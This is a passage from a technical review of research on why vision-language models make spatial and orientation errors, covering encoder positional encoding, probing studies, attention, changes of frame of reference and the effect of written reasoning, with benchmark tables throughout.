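| Encoder: rows and columns erased | 9.0 | 34.9 | 85.9 | 34.6 |
| Encoder: rows and columns shuffled | 9.7 | 44.0 | 82.8 | 30.7 |
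| Language model: rows and columns shuffled | 89.5 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 27.9 |
| Language model: all positions erased | 90.5 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 29.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The study's main table gives 8.99 as the What'sUp score after shuffling the encoder's positions, but its detailed results give 8.99 for erasing them and 9.7 for shuffling them. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. A caption also describes the language-model rows as changing only the positions of the words, while the discussion refers to the image vectors. The discussion is almost certainly right, because a model that had lost the order of its words would be unlikely to score 90 per cent.

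Disrupting the encoder's positions ruined the answers about layout but did much less harm to those about attributes. Changing the positions of image vectors in the language model made little difference. Shuffling the words' row and column numbers as well lowered the What'sUp score, but only to 80.8 per cent.

The best evidence that the encoder's positions supply the layout comes from another model, LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 98.8 per cent on one half of What'sUp with its positions unshuffled. Shuffling the encoder's column positions cut accuracy to about 48 per cent on left and right, but only to 92 per cent on "on" and 84 per cent on "under". Shuffling the row positions did more harm to "on" and "under", where accuracy fell to 76 and 71 per cent, than to left and right, where it stayed around 85 per cent.

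The size of a drop is harder to interpret. After the researchers erased the encoder's positions, Qwen2.5-VL classified none of the "left", "right" and "on" photographs correctly in the same half of the test, and 45.6 per cent of the "under" ones. If a model ignored the picture but always chose one of the four answers, its four scores would add up to 100. These add up to 45.6, so the model was either giving many invalid answers or misreading the pictures in a consistent way, rather than just losing information and guessing.

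LLaVA-OneVision shows the same problem more clearly. It scored 97.8 per cent on What'sUp when Zhang and colleagues gave every image vector the language-model position of the first one in the sequence, but zero when they gave every image vector the position of the last one. Both changes erase the same information about layout, so the zero must come from some other disruption. The researchers suggest that the last position has a special role because a summary of the whole image often comes at the end.

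### Whether the part a model uses is the part that limits it

An ablation shows that a model uses a component, but not that the component causes the model's usual mistakes. With its positional encoding intact, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.7 per cent on What'sUp, so the encoding was good enough for most of these questions. To show that the encoding is a bottleneck, researchers would have to improve it without changing anything else and see whether the remaining errors disappear.

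The ablation is even less informative about viewpoint. In azimuth transfer, the model is given two views of a simulated room and must say in which direction an object from the second view would be for someone standing at the first viewpoint and facing a given object. People scored 51.3 per cent. The intact model scored 27.3, where guessing gives 25, so it had almost no ability to lose. Erasing the encoder's positions raised the score to 34.6, perhaps because it changed which answers the model tended to give. The result shows that the intact model wasn't using position successfully, not that viewpoint tasks can be done without it.

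One result suggests that the handling of position causes some ordinary errors. In half of What'sUp, the intact Qwen2.5-VL scored 91.3 per cent on the "right" photographs but only 43.7 per cent on the "left" ones. Erasing the positions of image vectors in the language model raised the "left" score to 73.8 per cent without lowering the "right" score. The other half of the test showed no such imbalance. Liu and colleagues also found that the position offsets between words and patches sometimes do harm.

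Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for a bottleneck in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, which examines five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families that make mistakes on natural photographs. They trained probes on an object's image vectors to tell which of three places in a row it occupied, and the probes were almost always right. The probes also worked on empty background patches, which carried information about the order of nearby objects. Amplifying this signal from the encoder across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' errors on spatial questions about COCO photographs.

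This supports the idea that layout information can be too weak by the time the language model uses it. It also means the encoder had captured the layout in many of the pictures the models got wrong, since the correction used the encoder's own signal. The questions were again about where objects are, not which way they face.

### Arguments for new designs

In *Scaling and Beyond*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call for changes throughout the model because spatial information could be lost at every stage from the encoder to the answer. Encoders that learn a fixed vector for each position may perform poorly when an image is rotated or shifted, while those that record only the offsets between patches may handle precise distances poorly. Some connectors compress many patch vectors into a few to save computation, which can mix patches from different parts of the image.

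*Scaling and Beyond* criticises both flattening and the causal mask in the language model. The mask lets each vector draw only on those before it, which suits text because a model writes it in order. In an eight-by-eight grid of image vectors, however, vector 20 can use information from vector 12, directly above it, but not from vector 28, directly below. The harm is probably limited, because the encoder has already let all the patches exchange information in both directions, and the words of a question that follows the image can draw on every image vector. The paper cites better results on a spatial benchmark from models with looser masks, but it is a position paper and doesn't test most of its proposals.

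The paper blames training data as well as architecture. It says that training sets contain few spatial words and that even those with detailed captions rarely describe rotation or a change of viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues' ablation study makes a stronger case for new designs, partly because the gains from its fine-tuning experiments levelled off early.

Pyo and Chiang (2026), in *Where's the Chicken?*, argue that spatial errors persist despite huge datasets and larger models, so the architecture and the training objective must be the root cause. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the added data lack the same information as the earlier data. They also shuffled the image vectors in Qwen3-VL and got nearly the same caption, but a caption that lists the objects in a scene doesn't depend much on their arrangement.

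Their argument about the limits of positional encoding is more convincing. Even a perfect encoding of rows and columns wouldn't show whether water is inside a cup or one object hides another, because these depend on depth and the structure of the scene. It also wouldn't show a car's heading, which a model has to infer from the content of the patches.

For that reason, Pyo and Chiang favour changing how encoders learn. One of their examples is CLOC, a version of contrastive pretraining that matches descriptions to regions of an image as well as to the whole image. It slightly improves on CLIP at ordinary image tasks and reaches about 57 per cent on tasks that involve regions. But retraining an encoder is expensive, and the new objective, like SigLIP 2's, needs new training data, here text tied to regions.

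## The case that the language model fails to use what the encoder supplies

Retraining an encoder is worthwhile only if the encoder is the part that fails. A third explanation is that the encoder's vectors already contain an object's orientation, but the language model doesn't use it to answer correctly. The main evidence comes from comparing what a probe can recover from a VLM's internal vectors with what the VLM writes about the same picture.

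### Angles that a probe finds and the model misses

Gopinath and colleagues made this comparison for four open VLMs to test the claim, made by Tong and colleagues among others, that the encoder is to blame. They gave the two models that accept pairs of images an original and a rotated copy. They rotated six photographs as a whole, and in three other scenes they rotated only the objects. Each set had 180 pictures, one degree apart. For the two older models, which take one image at a time, they rotated round cut-outs like the dog on the beach, in three sizes, through a full circle.

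As in the example of the dog, each probe consisted of two ridge regressions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. The two outputs together give the angle; for example, a sine of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.87 mean 30°. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which makes it possible to fit hundreds of thousands of weights to a few hundred pictures.

| VLM | Encoder | Largest mean error of any probe | VLM's most common answer for the dog |
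|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP | 2.3° | 90°, for 149 of 180 pictures |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its own Vision Transformer | 2.9° | 90°, for 142 of 180 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 2.1° | 90°, for 25 of 72 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | CLIP | 0.9° | 90°, for 40 of 72 |

LLaVA-1.5 gave a usable angle for 58 of its 72 pictures, and 16 of those angles were within 45° of the truth. Random angles would be that close about a quarter of the time, which is 14 or 15 of the 58. The model's answers therefore contained almost no information about the dog's orientation, although a linear rule could recover it from the encoder's vectors to within about a degree.

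### What a probe of one picture can show

This result counts against the simplest version of the encoder explanation, in which the angle is lost before it reaches the language model. It is much weaker evidence that encoders represent orientation in a general way, because each probe dealt with a single scene. With a random 80:20 split, about 96 per cent of test pictures have a training picture only one degree away, so the probe mostly has to interpolate between nearby angles.

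Raw pixels would probably allow the same thing. Suppose the average position of the brightness in an upright cut-out, measured from the point it turns about, is (10, 0). Turning the cut-out by θ moves this point to

(10 cos θ, 10 sin θ)

The total brightness of a turning disc stays the same, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of pixel values, which a linear probe can compute. Dividing by 10 gives the cosine and sine of the angle. This works for almost any picture, whether or not it shows a recognisable object, and an unchanging background only adds a constant. Gopinath and colleagues don't report a probe on raw pixels, so their low errors show that the encoder preserves the angle, but not that it makes the angle easier to find.

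The team's follow-up shows how specific the probes were. When the background turned along with the cut-out, probes trained on a fixed background had average errors of 78° to 97°, close to the 90° expected from random guessing. A rule based on the brightness of the whole picture would fail in the same way. Adding turned backgrounds to the training set largely solved the problem. Probes trained on a cut-out over a grid or chessboard then had errors below 4° when tested on plain stripes, although the object in the cut-out was still the same.

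### Probes of direction in three dimensions

Rotating an image only moves its contents around, but when a car turns, some of its surfaces disappear from view and others appear. A probe for the car's heading has to work despite this change in appearance.

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested eight frozen models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, on a three-dimensional problem with much stricter controls. Each computer-generated scene has a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moves around them, the software adjusts its aim and zoom to keep the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels. A probe can therefore infer the viewing direction only from the spheres' apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the floor, not from the spheres' positions.

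The probes recovered the viewing direction to within a few degrees on scenes not used in their training. Probes on the models' input vectors, before any processing, were several times less accurate. But a small network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did as well as the probes on the processed vectors, so a few simple cues could have explained the result. Ding then tested camera positions well outside the training range. The small network's mean error rose to 63°, while the error of probes on seven of the eight models, including CLIP and SigLIP, stayed between 6° and 8°.

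This is good evidence that encoders can represent a direction in space in a way that carries over to new scenes. But spheres have no front, so the test concerns the camera's direction relative to a pair of objects, not the direction one object faces. With scanned household objects, the pattern also differed from pair to pair, so a rule fitted to one pair may not work for another.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, probed frozen models for several kinds of pose. One test used photographs of heads, with four people kept out of the training set. Scores are R², the share of the variation in the true angles that a probe accounts for, so always guessing the average angle scores 0. DINOv3 scored 0.61 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.46. DINOv2 rose from 0.53 to 0.89 when the probe learned how to weight the patches instead of averaging them, so a low score may reflect a crude probe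 rather than missing information. On the rotation of household objects, all the models scored about 0.70, but that dataset has only 21 objects and gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Encoders look weaker when they have to match different views of the same thing. According to *PoseBench* (2026), the encoders that El Banani and colleagues probed in 2024 represented surfaces well from a single view but were not consistent across large changes of viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether frozen features could identify the parts of a scene from new angles. The DINO models did best, followed by CLIP, and SigLIP 2 did much worse. For tasks that depend on matching views, the language model may therefore receive poor information from the encoder.

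### The same gap in other visual tasks

The gap between probe results and the model's answers also appears in tasks other than rotation. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) connected four frozen encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and compared each encoder on its own with the complete VLM. In the matching tasks, a dot marks a point in one image and the model chooses the matching point from four dots in another. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they picked the dot whose patch vector was most similar to the marked point's. The table gives percentage scores for two of the encoders on four of the six tasks. "Blank" means the VLM received the question with an empty image.

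| Task | DINOv2 alone | VLM | VLM, blank | CLIP alone | VLM | VLM, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match corresponding parts of two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Which of two objects is nearer? | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Find the different object among several views | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

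On most of these tasks, the VLMs did little or no better with the picture than with a blank image. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the VLM that used it was not the best on any of them. A VLM's score can therefore be a poor guide to how much its encoder captures.

The comparison favours the encoders, because Fu and colleagues chose a suitable rule for each task and, for depth, trained an extra network on labelled examples. A VLM has to infer from the question what to compare. To test whether the prompt was the problem, the researchers added up to ten trainable vectors to it and tuned them on 1,000 examples, but this helped only slightly. They then used LoRA to tune the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of trainable weights each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

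The gains were smaller on finding the different object, which is the closest of the six tasks to judging pose. The team suggests that this task needs more abstract features than light tuning can capture, or that the training pictures were too unlike the test pictures. Either way, the evidence that the language model is at fault is weakest on the task most relevant to viewpoint.

Fu and colleagues also applied their matching rules inside the VLM and found that the image vectors stayed useful through the connector and nearly all the language model's layers. Shkolnikov, however, found that finger angles became harder to recover in the later layers of the language models, though the rotation of rigid objects did not. The language model may therefore lose some fine geometry even if it preserves coarse pose.

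Counting coloured blocks, another task in three-dimensional perception, offers a clear parallel. Each object has 10 to 15 blocks and is shown from two opposite sides, and an answer is correct only if the count for every colour is correct. People answer correctly for 93.3 per cent of objects, and Qwen3.5-27B does so for 3.0 per cent. But a probe trained on the vectors that enter the language model, using 800 other objects, gets every count right for 65.0 per cent. Training the language model on 800 objects, with the encoder and connector frozen, raises its score to 68.6 per cent.

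The conclusion also depends on the probe's design. Simpler probes, which averaged all the patches and were trained on fewer objects, recovered the exact counts for at most 3.5 per cent of objects. If those had been the only probes, the encoder would have looked like the obstacle.

### A signal spread over many numbers

Gopinath and colleagues suggest that a language model may struggle to use orientation because the encoder spreads the information across so many values. They copied values from the vectors for a picture turned by 9° into the vectors for other angles until the probe's estimate moved to 9°. This took at least 20,000 of the 590,000 values in LLaVA-1.5 and at least 540,000 of about 3.4 million in LLaVA-OneVision, even when they started with the values that the probe weighted most heavily.

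These counts partly reflect how ridge regression works. If two values carry the same information, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same prediction as weights of 0.5 on both. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight across both values. The experiment therefore measures how many values this probe uses, which may be more than the minimum needed.

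A widely spread signal isn't necessarily hard for a language model to use either. The position signal that Cui and colleagues amplified extends into the empty background, yet the language model uses it. They showed Qwen2-VL pictures of three coloured squares and asked questions such as which colour was to the right of another. They then replaced the internal vector from which the model produces its next word with the one from a second picture and question. When they did this in layers 20 to 22 of the language model, the answer became the colour in the first picture at the position the second question asked about. The swap had transferred a position, such as "third in the row", but not a colour. Further experiments traced most of this order information to the encoder. Language models can therefore use an encoder's geometry at least for positions, which come up in many more of their training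 questions than angles do.

### Attention on the wrong part of the picture

A language model also has to attend to the right patches. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA-1.5 on What'sUp in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* Image vectors made up about 90 per cent of the input but received only about 10 per cent of the attention. Raising the attention to all patches equally didn't improve the answers, so the amount of attention wasn't the main problem.

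The team then measured how much the attention overlapped with boxes around the objects in the question. In the 17th layer, this overlap separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95. A randomly chosen right answer therefore had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the first layer, the AUROC was 0.52.

Chen and colleagues used this to adjust the model as it answered. Attention turns the patches' scores s₁, s₂, … into shares, and the adjustment multiplies every score by a factor t:

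share of patch i = exp(t sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t sⱼ)

If two patches have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 2.7 times as much attention as the second when t = 1, 7.4 times as much when t = 2, and 1.6 times as much when t = 0.5. The method sharpens attention when the model is confident in its answer and flattens it otherwise. It raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on some tests, without training.

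The improvement suggests that misplaced attention helps cause errors. But the questions tested position (left, right, on and under) rather than orientation, and a model can attend to a car and still misjudge its heading. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong, so misplaced attention can't explain every failure.

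*Attention in Space* (2026) examined individual attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer, and found that few specialise in spatial tasks. Strengthening those heads improved the answers without retraining, and disabling them made the answers worse.

### Habits of language

The VLMs in Fu and colleagues' study tended to choose the same letters whether or not they could see the picture. The team measured this bias with the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for each letter to appear as often as it should. On the point-matching task, tuning the language model reduced this distance from 0.49 to 0.12, while tuning the encoder left it at 0.50. The preference for 90° among Gopinath and colleagues' models looks similar, as does the preference for 0°, 90° and 180° that OR-Bench found even without pictures.

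Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that such habits arise because VLMs tend to convert what they see into a name and then reason with the name, which fails when there is no name. Their test asks a model to match marked points in two images. On parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, Qwen3-VL-8B matched 65.3 per cent of points, close to the 68.6 per cent matched by comparing its internal vectors. On places without a common name, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame, the model matched 47.9 per cent and the vector comparison 61.6 per cent.

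The gap between the model's answers and its internal vectors was larger for random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B matched squiggles correctly 57.1 per cent of the time, while matching them by its internal vectors was correct 86.1 per cent of the time. The model was almost perfect on stars and circles. Asking it to reason in writing cut its score on squiggles to 37.7 per cent, apparently because the descriptions it produced were misleading. Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task helped more and did not make them rely on names.

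Shahgir and colleagues didn't test orientation, but their explanation would fit some of the errors models make in judging it. "Upright" and "upside down" are common descriptions, and models recognise both fairly well. Few captions distinguish a chair turned by 35° from one turned by 60°, so a model that relies on names has little basis for telling them apart.

### Angles written as text

A model that has the right angle must still write it down. Liang and colleagues criticize the usual training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. This loss ignores how far the wrong answers are from the correct one. If each angle is a single token and the correct answer is 90, one model might give a probability of 0.1 to 90 and 0.9 to 89, while another gives 0.1 to 90 and 0.9 to 10. Both have a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, although the first model's average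 error is 0.9° and the second's is 72°.

This loss makes learning less efficient, but it doesn't stop a model from learning angles. The correct token still has the lowest loss, and with enough examples a model can learn that similar pictures have similar angles. This is consistent with the first Orient Anything study, in which giving partial credit for near misses produced a small gain.

Shkolnikov tested how accurately models could estimate, in text, how far each finger was bent in photographs of hands. Without tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's best text answers had a mean error of 20.0°, even with three worked examples in the prompt, while a linear probe of the same model had an error of 7.3°. The best probe of any model, on SigLIP 2, had an error of 6.1°. After LoRA tuning on 2,000 images, Qwen's text answers had an error of 7.5°, and Gemma 3 4B's had an error of 6.5°, about the same as a probe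 of Gemma.

These figures probably overstate how much of the original gap came from a failure to read the picture. The best probe had an R² of 0.56, so its root-mean-square error was √(1 − 0.56), or about 0.66, times that of always answering with the average angle. If mean errors scale roughly the same way, always giving the average would produce a mean error of about 9°. The untuned model did worse than that, so much of the gain from tuning could have come from learning how far fingers usually bend. The tuned models also learned to use the picture, since their R² was 0.30 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

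The tuned models' remaining errors fit the criticism of the loss. About 6 per cent of the tuned Gemma's answers and 9 per cent of the tuned Qwen's were wrong by more than 20°, and R² was lower than for the probes even though the average error was about the same. A loss that penalises distant angles more heavily might remove some of these large errors. But the tuned models wrote their angles as ordinary text, so the text format alone can't account for an error of 20°.

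### Why this doesn't settle the cause

A language model may fail to use useful vectors from the encoder because of its training data or its architecture. If the training captions and questions seldom depend on an angle, they do little to teach the model to extract one. The connector, the attention or the number tokens could also make the angle harder to extract than necessary. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) traced some of LLaVA's position errors to either a weak encoder or poor integration of its output with the language model. Either the training data or the architecture could cause that poor integration.

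The tuning experiments favour the training explanation for the tasks they cover. Language models learned to report finger angles and block counts about as well as a probe could, with no architectural change beyond LoRA. Shkolnikov attributes the gap to a lack of training in the path from image to text, and Shahgir and colleagues blame shortcuts learned in training rather than a basic limit of the architecture. Jung and colleagues' gains on facing directions, achieved with frozen encoders, also support the training explanation.

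But a model can learn to answer one question without learning to use the underlying information for others. After its training on block counts, Qwen3.5-27B correctly named an object's most common colours only 35.0 per cent of the time from the pictures, but 74.2 per cent of the time when given its own counts as text. A supporter of new architectures could reasonably reply that a design that needs separate training for such closely related questions is part of the problem.

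## Whether models fail at seeing orientation or at working out another view

To say which side of the car the dog is on from the car's point of view, a model has to read the car's heading from the picture and then convert the dog's position into the car's frame of reference. It can get the first step right and still put the dog on the wrong side. Failures at the two steps produce different patterns of error, and researchers can also supply one step and test whether the model can do the other.

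### The errors each failure predicts

If a model misreads the car's heading but correctly converts to the car's point of view, its mistakes will depend on where the dog is. If the dog is directly beside the car, the answer stays correct until the heading is off by more than 90°. If the dog is 20° to one side of the car's nose, an error of just over 20° can swap left and right. The model should also give the wrong heading when asked for it directly, and its mistakes should disappear when the prompt states the true heading.

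A model that skips the change of frame answers from the camera's side instead. It is always right about a car facing away from the camera, whose left and right match the viewer's, and always wrong about a car facing the camera. Let θ be the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which the camera points. If the dog is equally likely to be in any direction from the car, the two frames disagree about left and right in a share θ/180° of cases, so

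accuracy = 1 − θ/180°

Accuracy under this rule is 100 per cent at 0°, 50 per cent at 90° and zero at 180°. The average over all headings is 50 per cent, so a model that follows the rule perfectly can appear to be guessing.

Testing a model on a car that faces away from the camera can show whether it confuses the car's front with its back or ignores the car's frame of reference. A model that confuses front and back gets the answer wrong, while one that ignores the frame of reference gets it right. If the car faces the camera, both errors produce the same wrong answer.

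In *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation*, Lee, Je and colleagues (2025) tested how accuracy changes with θ. They made 60 computer-generated scenes, each seen from 20 evenly spaced camera directions, and asked about left and right from the position of something in the scene, the reference viewer. The VLMs were almost perfect when the camera looked the same way as the reference viewer, and their accuracy fell quickly as θ grew. They did worst near 180°, as the rule above predicts, even though the reference viewer's front is in full view there. This suggests that reading the heading is not the main problem.

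The same team's results on photographs from 3DSRBench, a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning, also fit this pattern. Seven general VLMs scored between 2.0 and 41.0 per cent on questions about left and right from an object's own viewpoint, where guessing would give 50. People and animals in photographs often face the camera, so a model that uses the viewer's frame would score below chance. GPT-4o had the lowest score, though some of its errors may have been unusable answers.

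### Supplying the heading

Stating the heading in the prompt seems a simple way to find the weak step, but the result can mislead. Let p be the probability that a model reads the heading correctly and q the probability that it changes the frame correctly. If the errors are independent and each one swaps left and right, two errors cancel out, so

P(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the model is right 62 per cent of the time. Supplying the heading raises this to 70 per cent, and supplying the change of frame raises it to 80 per cent. But if q is 0.5, supplying the heading makes no difference, however badly the model reads it. A small gain from supplying the heading therefore shows that something else is wrong, not that the model read the heading correctly.

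In Góral and colleagues' LEGO experiment, stating the direction the figure faced barely helped models judge whether the figure could see the object. On separate questions, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 95.8 per cent on the object's compass direction from the figure and 64.6 per cent on the direction the figure faced. It must therefore have answered both correctly for at least 60.4 per cent of the pictures (95.8 + 64.6 − 100). It scored only 39.6 per cent on where the object was from the figure's viewpoint, so it failed that question on at least a fifth of the pictures despite answering both simpler questions correctly.

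By the same calculation, GPT-4o got both right at least 71.5 per cent of the time, but its final score was 59.0. For Qwen3-8B, the minimum of 34.7 per cent is below its final score of 36.8, so its errors could all have come from misreading the picture. These bounds are approximate because some answers earned partial credit. The researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation and limited replies to 128 tokens, so a model couldn't build on its earlier answers or reason at length.

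### Redrawing the scene from the other viewpoint

Lee and colleagues then gave both steps to outside software. Their method, Abstract Perspective Change, first has a VLM list the objects that matter to the question. Separate specialist models find each object, outline it and estimate its depth, which together give its position in space. Orient Anything, described earlier, estimates which way each object faces. The VLM then names the object whose viewpoint the question asks for, and ordinary code moves the origin to that object and turns the axes to match its heading. For the car, the dog's coordinates would change from (2,5) to (−2,0), which puts the dog two units to the car's left.

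The VLM receives the result either as text giving the new coordinates or as a simple picture of the scene from the new viewpoint, with a coloured cube for each object. With the picture, the question changes too, so "Is the dog on the left?" becomes a question about, say, the red box. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-VL. The synthetic scenes are an extension of COMFORT, the photographs come from 3DSRBench, and guessing would score 50% throughout.

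| Question, from an object's viewpoint | VLM alone | New coordinates | Redrawn scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: left or right? | 43.3 | 88.7 | 89.7 |
| Synthetic: which is closer? | 74.3 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Synthetic: is it visible? | 51.3 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Synthetic: which way does it face? | 43.0 | 62.0 | 88.3 |
| Photographs: left or right? | 35.0 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| Photographs: is it visible? | 45.1 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
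| Photographs: which way does it face? | 53.5 | 61.0 | 66.5 |

The overall gains can't show which step the VLM was missing, because the software performs both steps. But the picture and the coordinates give the same positions, and on synthetic scenes Qwen2.5-VL scored higher with the picture than with the coordinates, by 19 points for visibility and 26 for facing. It therefore made mistakes even when the coordinates were already in the right frame and it only had to interpret them. Lee and colleagues attribute this to simple logical errors.

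On left-right questions, using the redrawn scene gave scores of 89.7 per cent on synthetic images and 72.8 per cent on photographs. The software changes the frame exactly, so this drop must come mostly from the earlier stages. The team attributes a similar drop on visibility questions to errors in the estimated positions and orientations. When software handles the change of frame, estimating heading from photographs becomes one of the main limits.

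Adding a more realistic picture of the new view did not help. With pictures from ViewCrafter, a model that generates new views from a single photograph, accuracy on left-right questions about photographs was 28.4 per cent, lower than with no added picture. The generated views contained noise and invented details. Plain cubes worked better because they kept only the positions that the question depended on.

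*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) takes a similar approach, using outside tools to reconstruct the scene and then code to change the frame of reference. It reports gains of about 10 per cent on questions asked from another viewpoint, across several families of VLM and without additional training. These gains also reflect the combined effect of both steps.

A more informative test gives a model the geometry but leaves it to work out the change of frame. In the first Orient Anything study, a language model given estimated positions and orientations as text still couldn't solve nearly half the questions, partly because the estimates contained errors. When SpaceCast-Bench supplied every object's position and orientation, closed models gained almost three times as much as general-purpose open ones. Many open models therefore seem to have trouble using geometry as well as perceiving it.

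Individual transcripts show both kinds of failure. In one example from *MultiView-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 looked at a sphere and a cube from the side, missed the sideways offset between them, and later based its final answer on that mistake. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly worked out which plane it needed to see, but then chose a camera angle that wouldn't show it. These are single cases, so they don't show how common each failure is.

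### Predicting a half turn

Rotating an image by 180 degrees is a simpler change of view because it hides nothing and involves no depth. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang and colleagues used 342 strings made from the characters 6, 9, b, q, d and p, which remain readable when rotated. The right answer reverses the order of the characters and replaces each with its rotated form, so "6b" becomes "q9".

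The best of the nine models correctly predicted 6.14 per cent of the turned strings, and the other eight scored between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. Guessing a string of the right length at random from the six characters would score about 0.7 per cent. Some wrong answers were half right. For "6b", several models answered "b6", which reverses the order but leaves the characters unturned. Another model answered "9q", which turns the characters but keeps the order.

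Explaining the rule in the prompt didn't help; the best score was 3.2 per cent. Replacing the images with plain text didn't help either. Four of the six models tested this way read every string perfectly, but none predicted more than 3.2 per cent of the turned versions, so poor vision can't explain this failure.

The models did somewhat better with 68 drawings and icons that look like something else when upside down. They predicted the second meaning in 9 to 26 per cent of cases and recognised it in 41 to 59 per cent when shown the turned picture. They therefore had trouble reading the turned picture, but more trouble predicting what it would show.

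Wang and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-VL-9B to see whether it had worked out the turned string without writing it. When the model was predicting from an image, its internal state was closer to its state when reading an image of the turned string than to its state when predicting from plain text. In the late layers, however, the original string became the more likely answer. The team suggests that the model forms some representation of the turned string and then fails to use it. But the two closest conditions both included an image and a prompt that mentioned rotation, and either could explain the similarity. The comparison didn't include an image of the original string with the same wording, which would have helped to rule this out.

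These were all fairly small open models, prompted to give only the string. The result shows that such models can't make this change in a short answer. A large model that writes out each character might do much better.

### The same questions as text and as pictures

An older benchmark, SpatialEval, compared text and image input more widely. Wang, Ming and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* Each of its maps, mazes and grids of animals comes as a picture and as a text description that is enough to answer the question. The researchers compared language models given the text with VLMs that were built on the same language models and given the pictures.

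On the grids, Mistral-7B scored 62.1 per cent from text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 47.1 per cent from pictures. The questions mostly asked for a count or the animal in a given cell, and the text listed the animals row by row, so much of the difference probably comes from errors in reading the picture. VLMs often did better than the original language models when both received only text, so visual training hadn't damaged the language model.

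Text made much less difference on maps and mazes, where only a few models clearly beat guessing in either form. Some maze questions require a change of frame because they ask how many right turns a path contains, and a right turn depends on the direction of travel. For example, someone moving down the page turns right towards the page's left edge. The models were weak at these tasks even when they had the complete maze as text.

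All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. SpatialEval's comparison is still useful because it shows that removing the need to see helps with some spatial tasks and hardly at all with others.

### What longer written reasoning changes

If a model has the right information but can't switch to another frame of reference in a single step, writing out the steps might help. *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that this helped GPT-4o estimate distances. When its answer used an object of familiar size as a reference, such as a kitchen counter, the estimate was between half and twice the true value 83 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent otherwise. Those answers drew on a fact the model already knew, such as the usual height of a counter, but no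 such fact gives the direction a particular car is facing.

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 13 spatial benchmarks. Reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 3 per cent. The table gives percentage scores for two of the benchmarks, first for direct answers and then with reasoning. 3DSRBench includes questions about orientation, and MindCube asks about scenes shown from several viewpoints.

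| | 3DSRBench | MindCube |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.4 → 57.1 | 35.1 → 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.7 → 61.7 | 42.5 → 39.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.8 → 56.1 | 47.1 → 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 → 63.2 | 47.2 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 59.7 → 60.7 | 35.1 → 35.1 |

Reasoning slightly improved most of these models' scores on 3DSRBench but lowered most of their scores on MindCube. GPT-5 averaged 69.7 per cent over all 13 benchmarks when answering directly and 69.0 per cent with reasoning. Since GPT-5 can reason internally before a "direct" answer, the comparison may not measure the full effect of reasoning.

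Kancheti and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank grey images and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4 per cent of the time when answering directly but only 43.4 per cent when reasoning first. One model reasoned in detail about the position of a cave even though the image was blank, apparently relying on the fact that caves are usually lower than trees.

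Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, explains that such writing does harm even when the picture is real, because once an open model has written down a spatial relation, its answer depends mostly on that sentence rather than on the picture. Zhang tested this by swapping 151 photographs for their mirror images, which reverses left and right. The swap moved direct answers by an average of 69.6 points, where 100 means they always followed the image. When the model had to answer from the reasoning it had written about the original photograph, the swap moved its answers by only 3.4 points.

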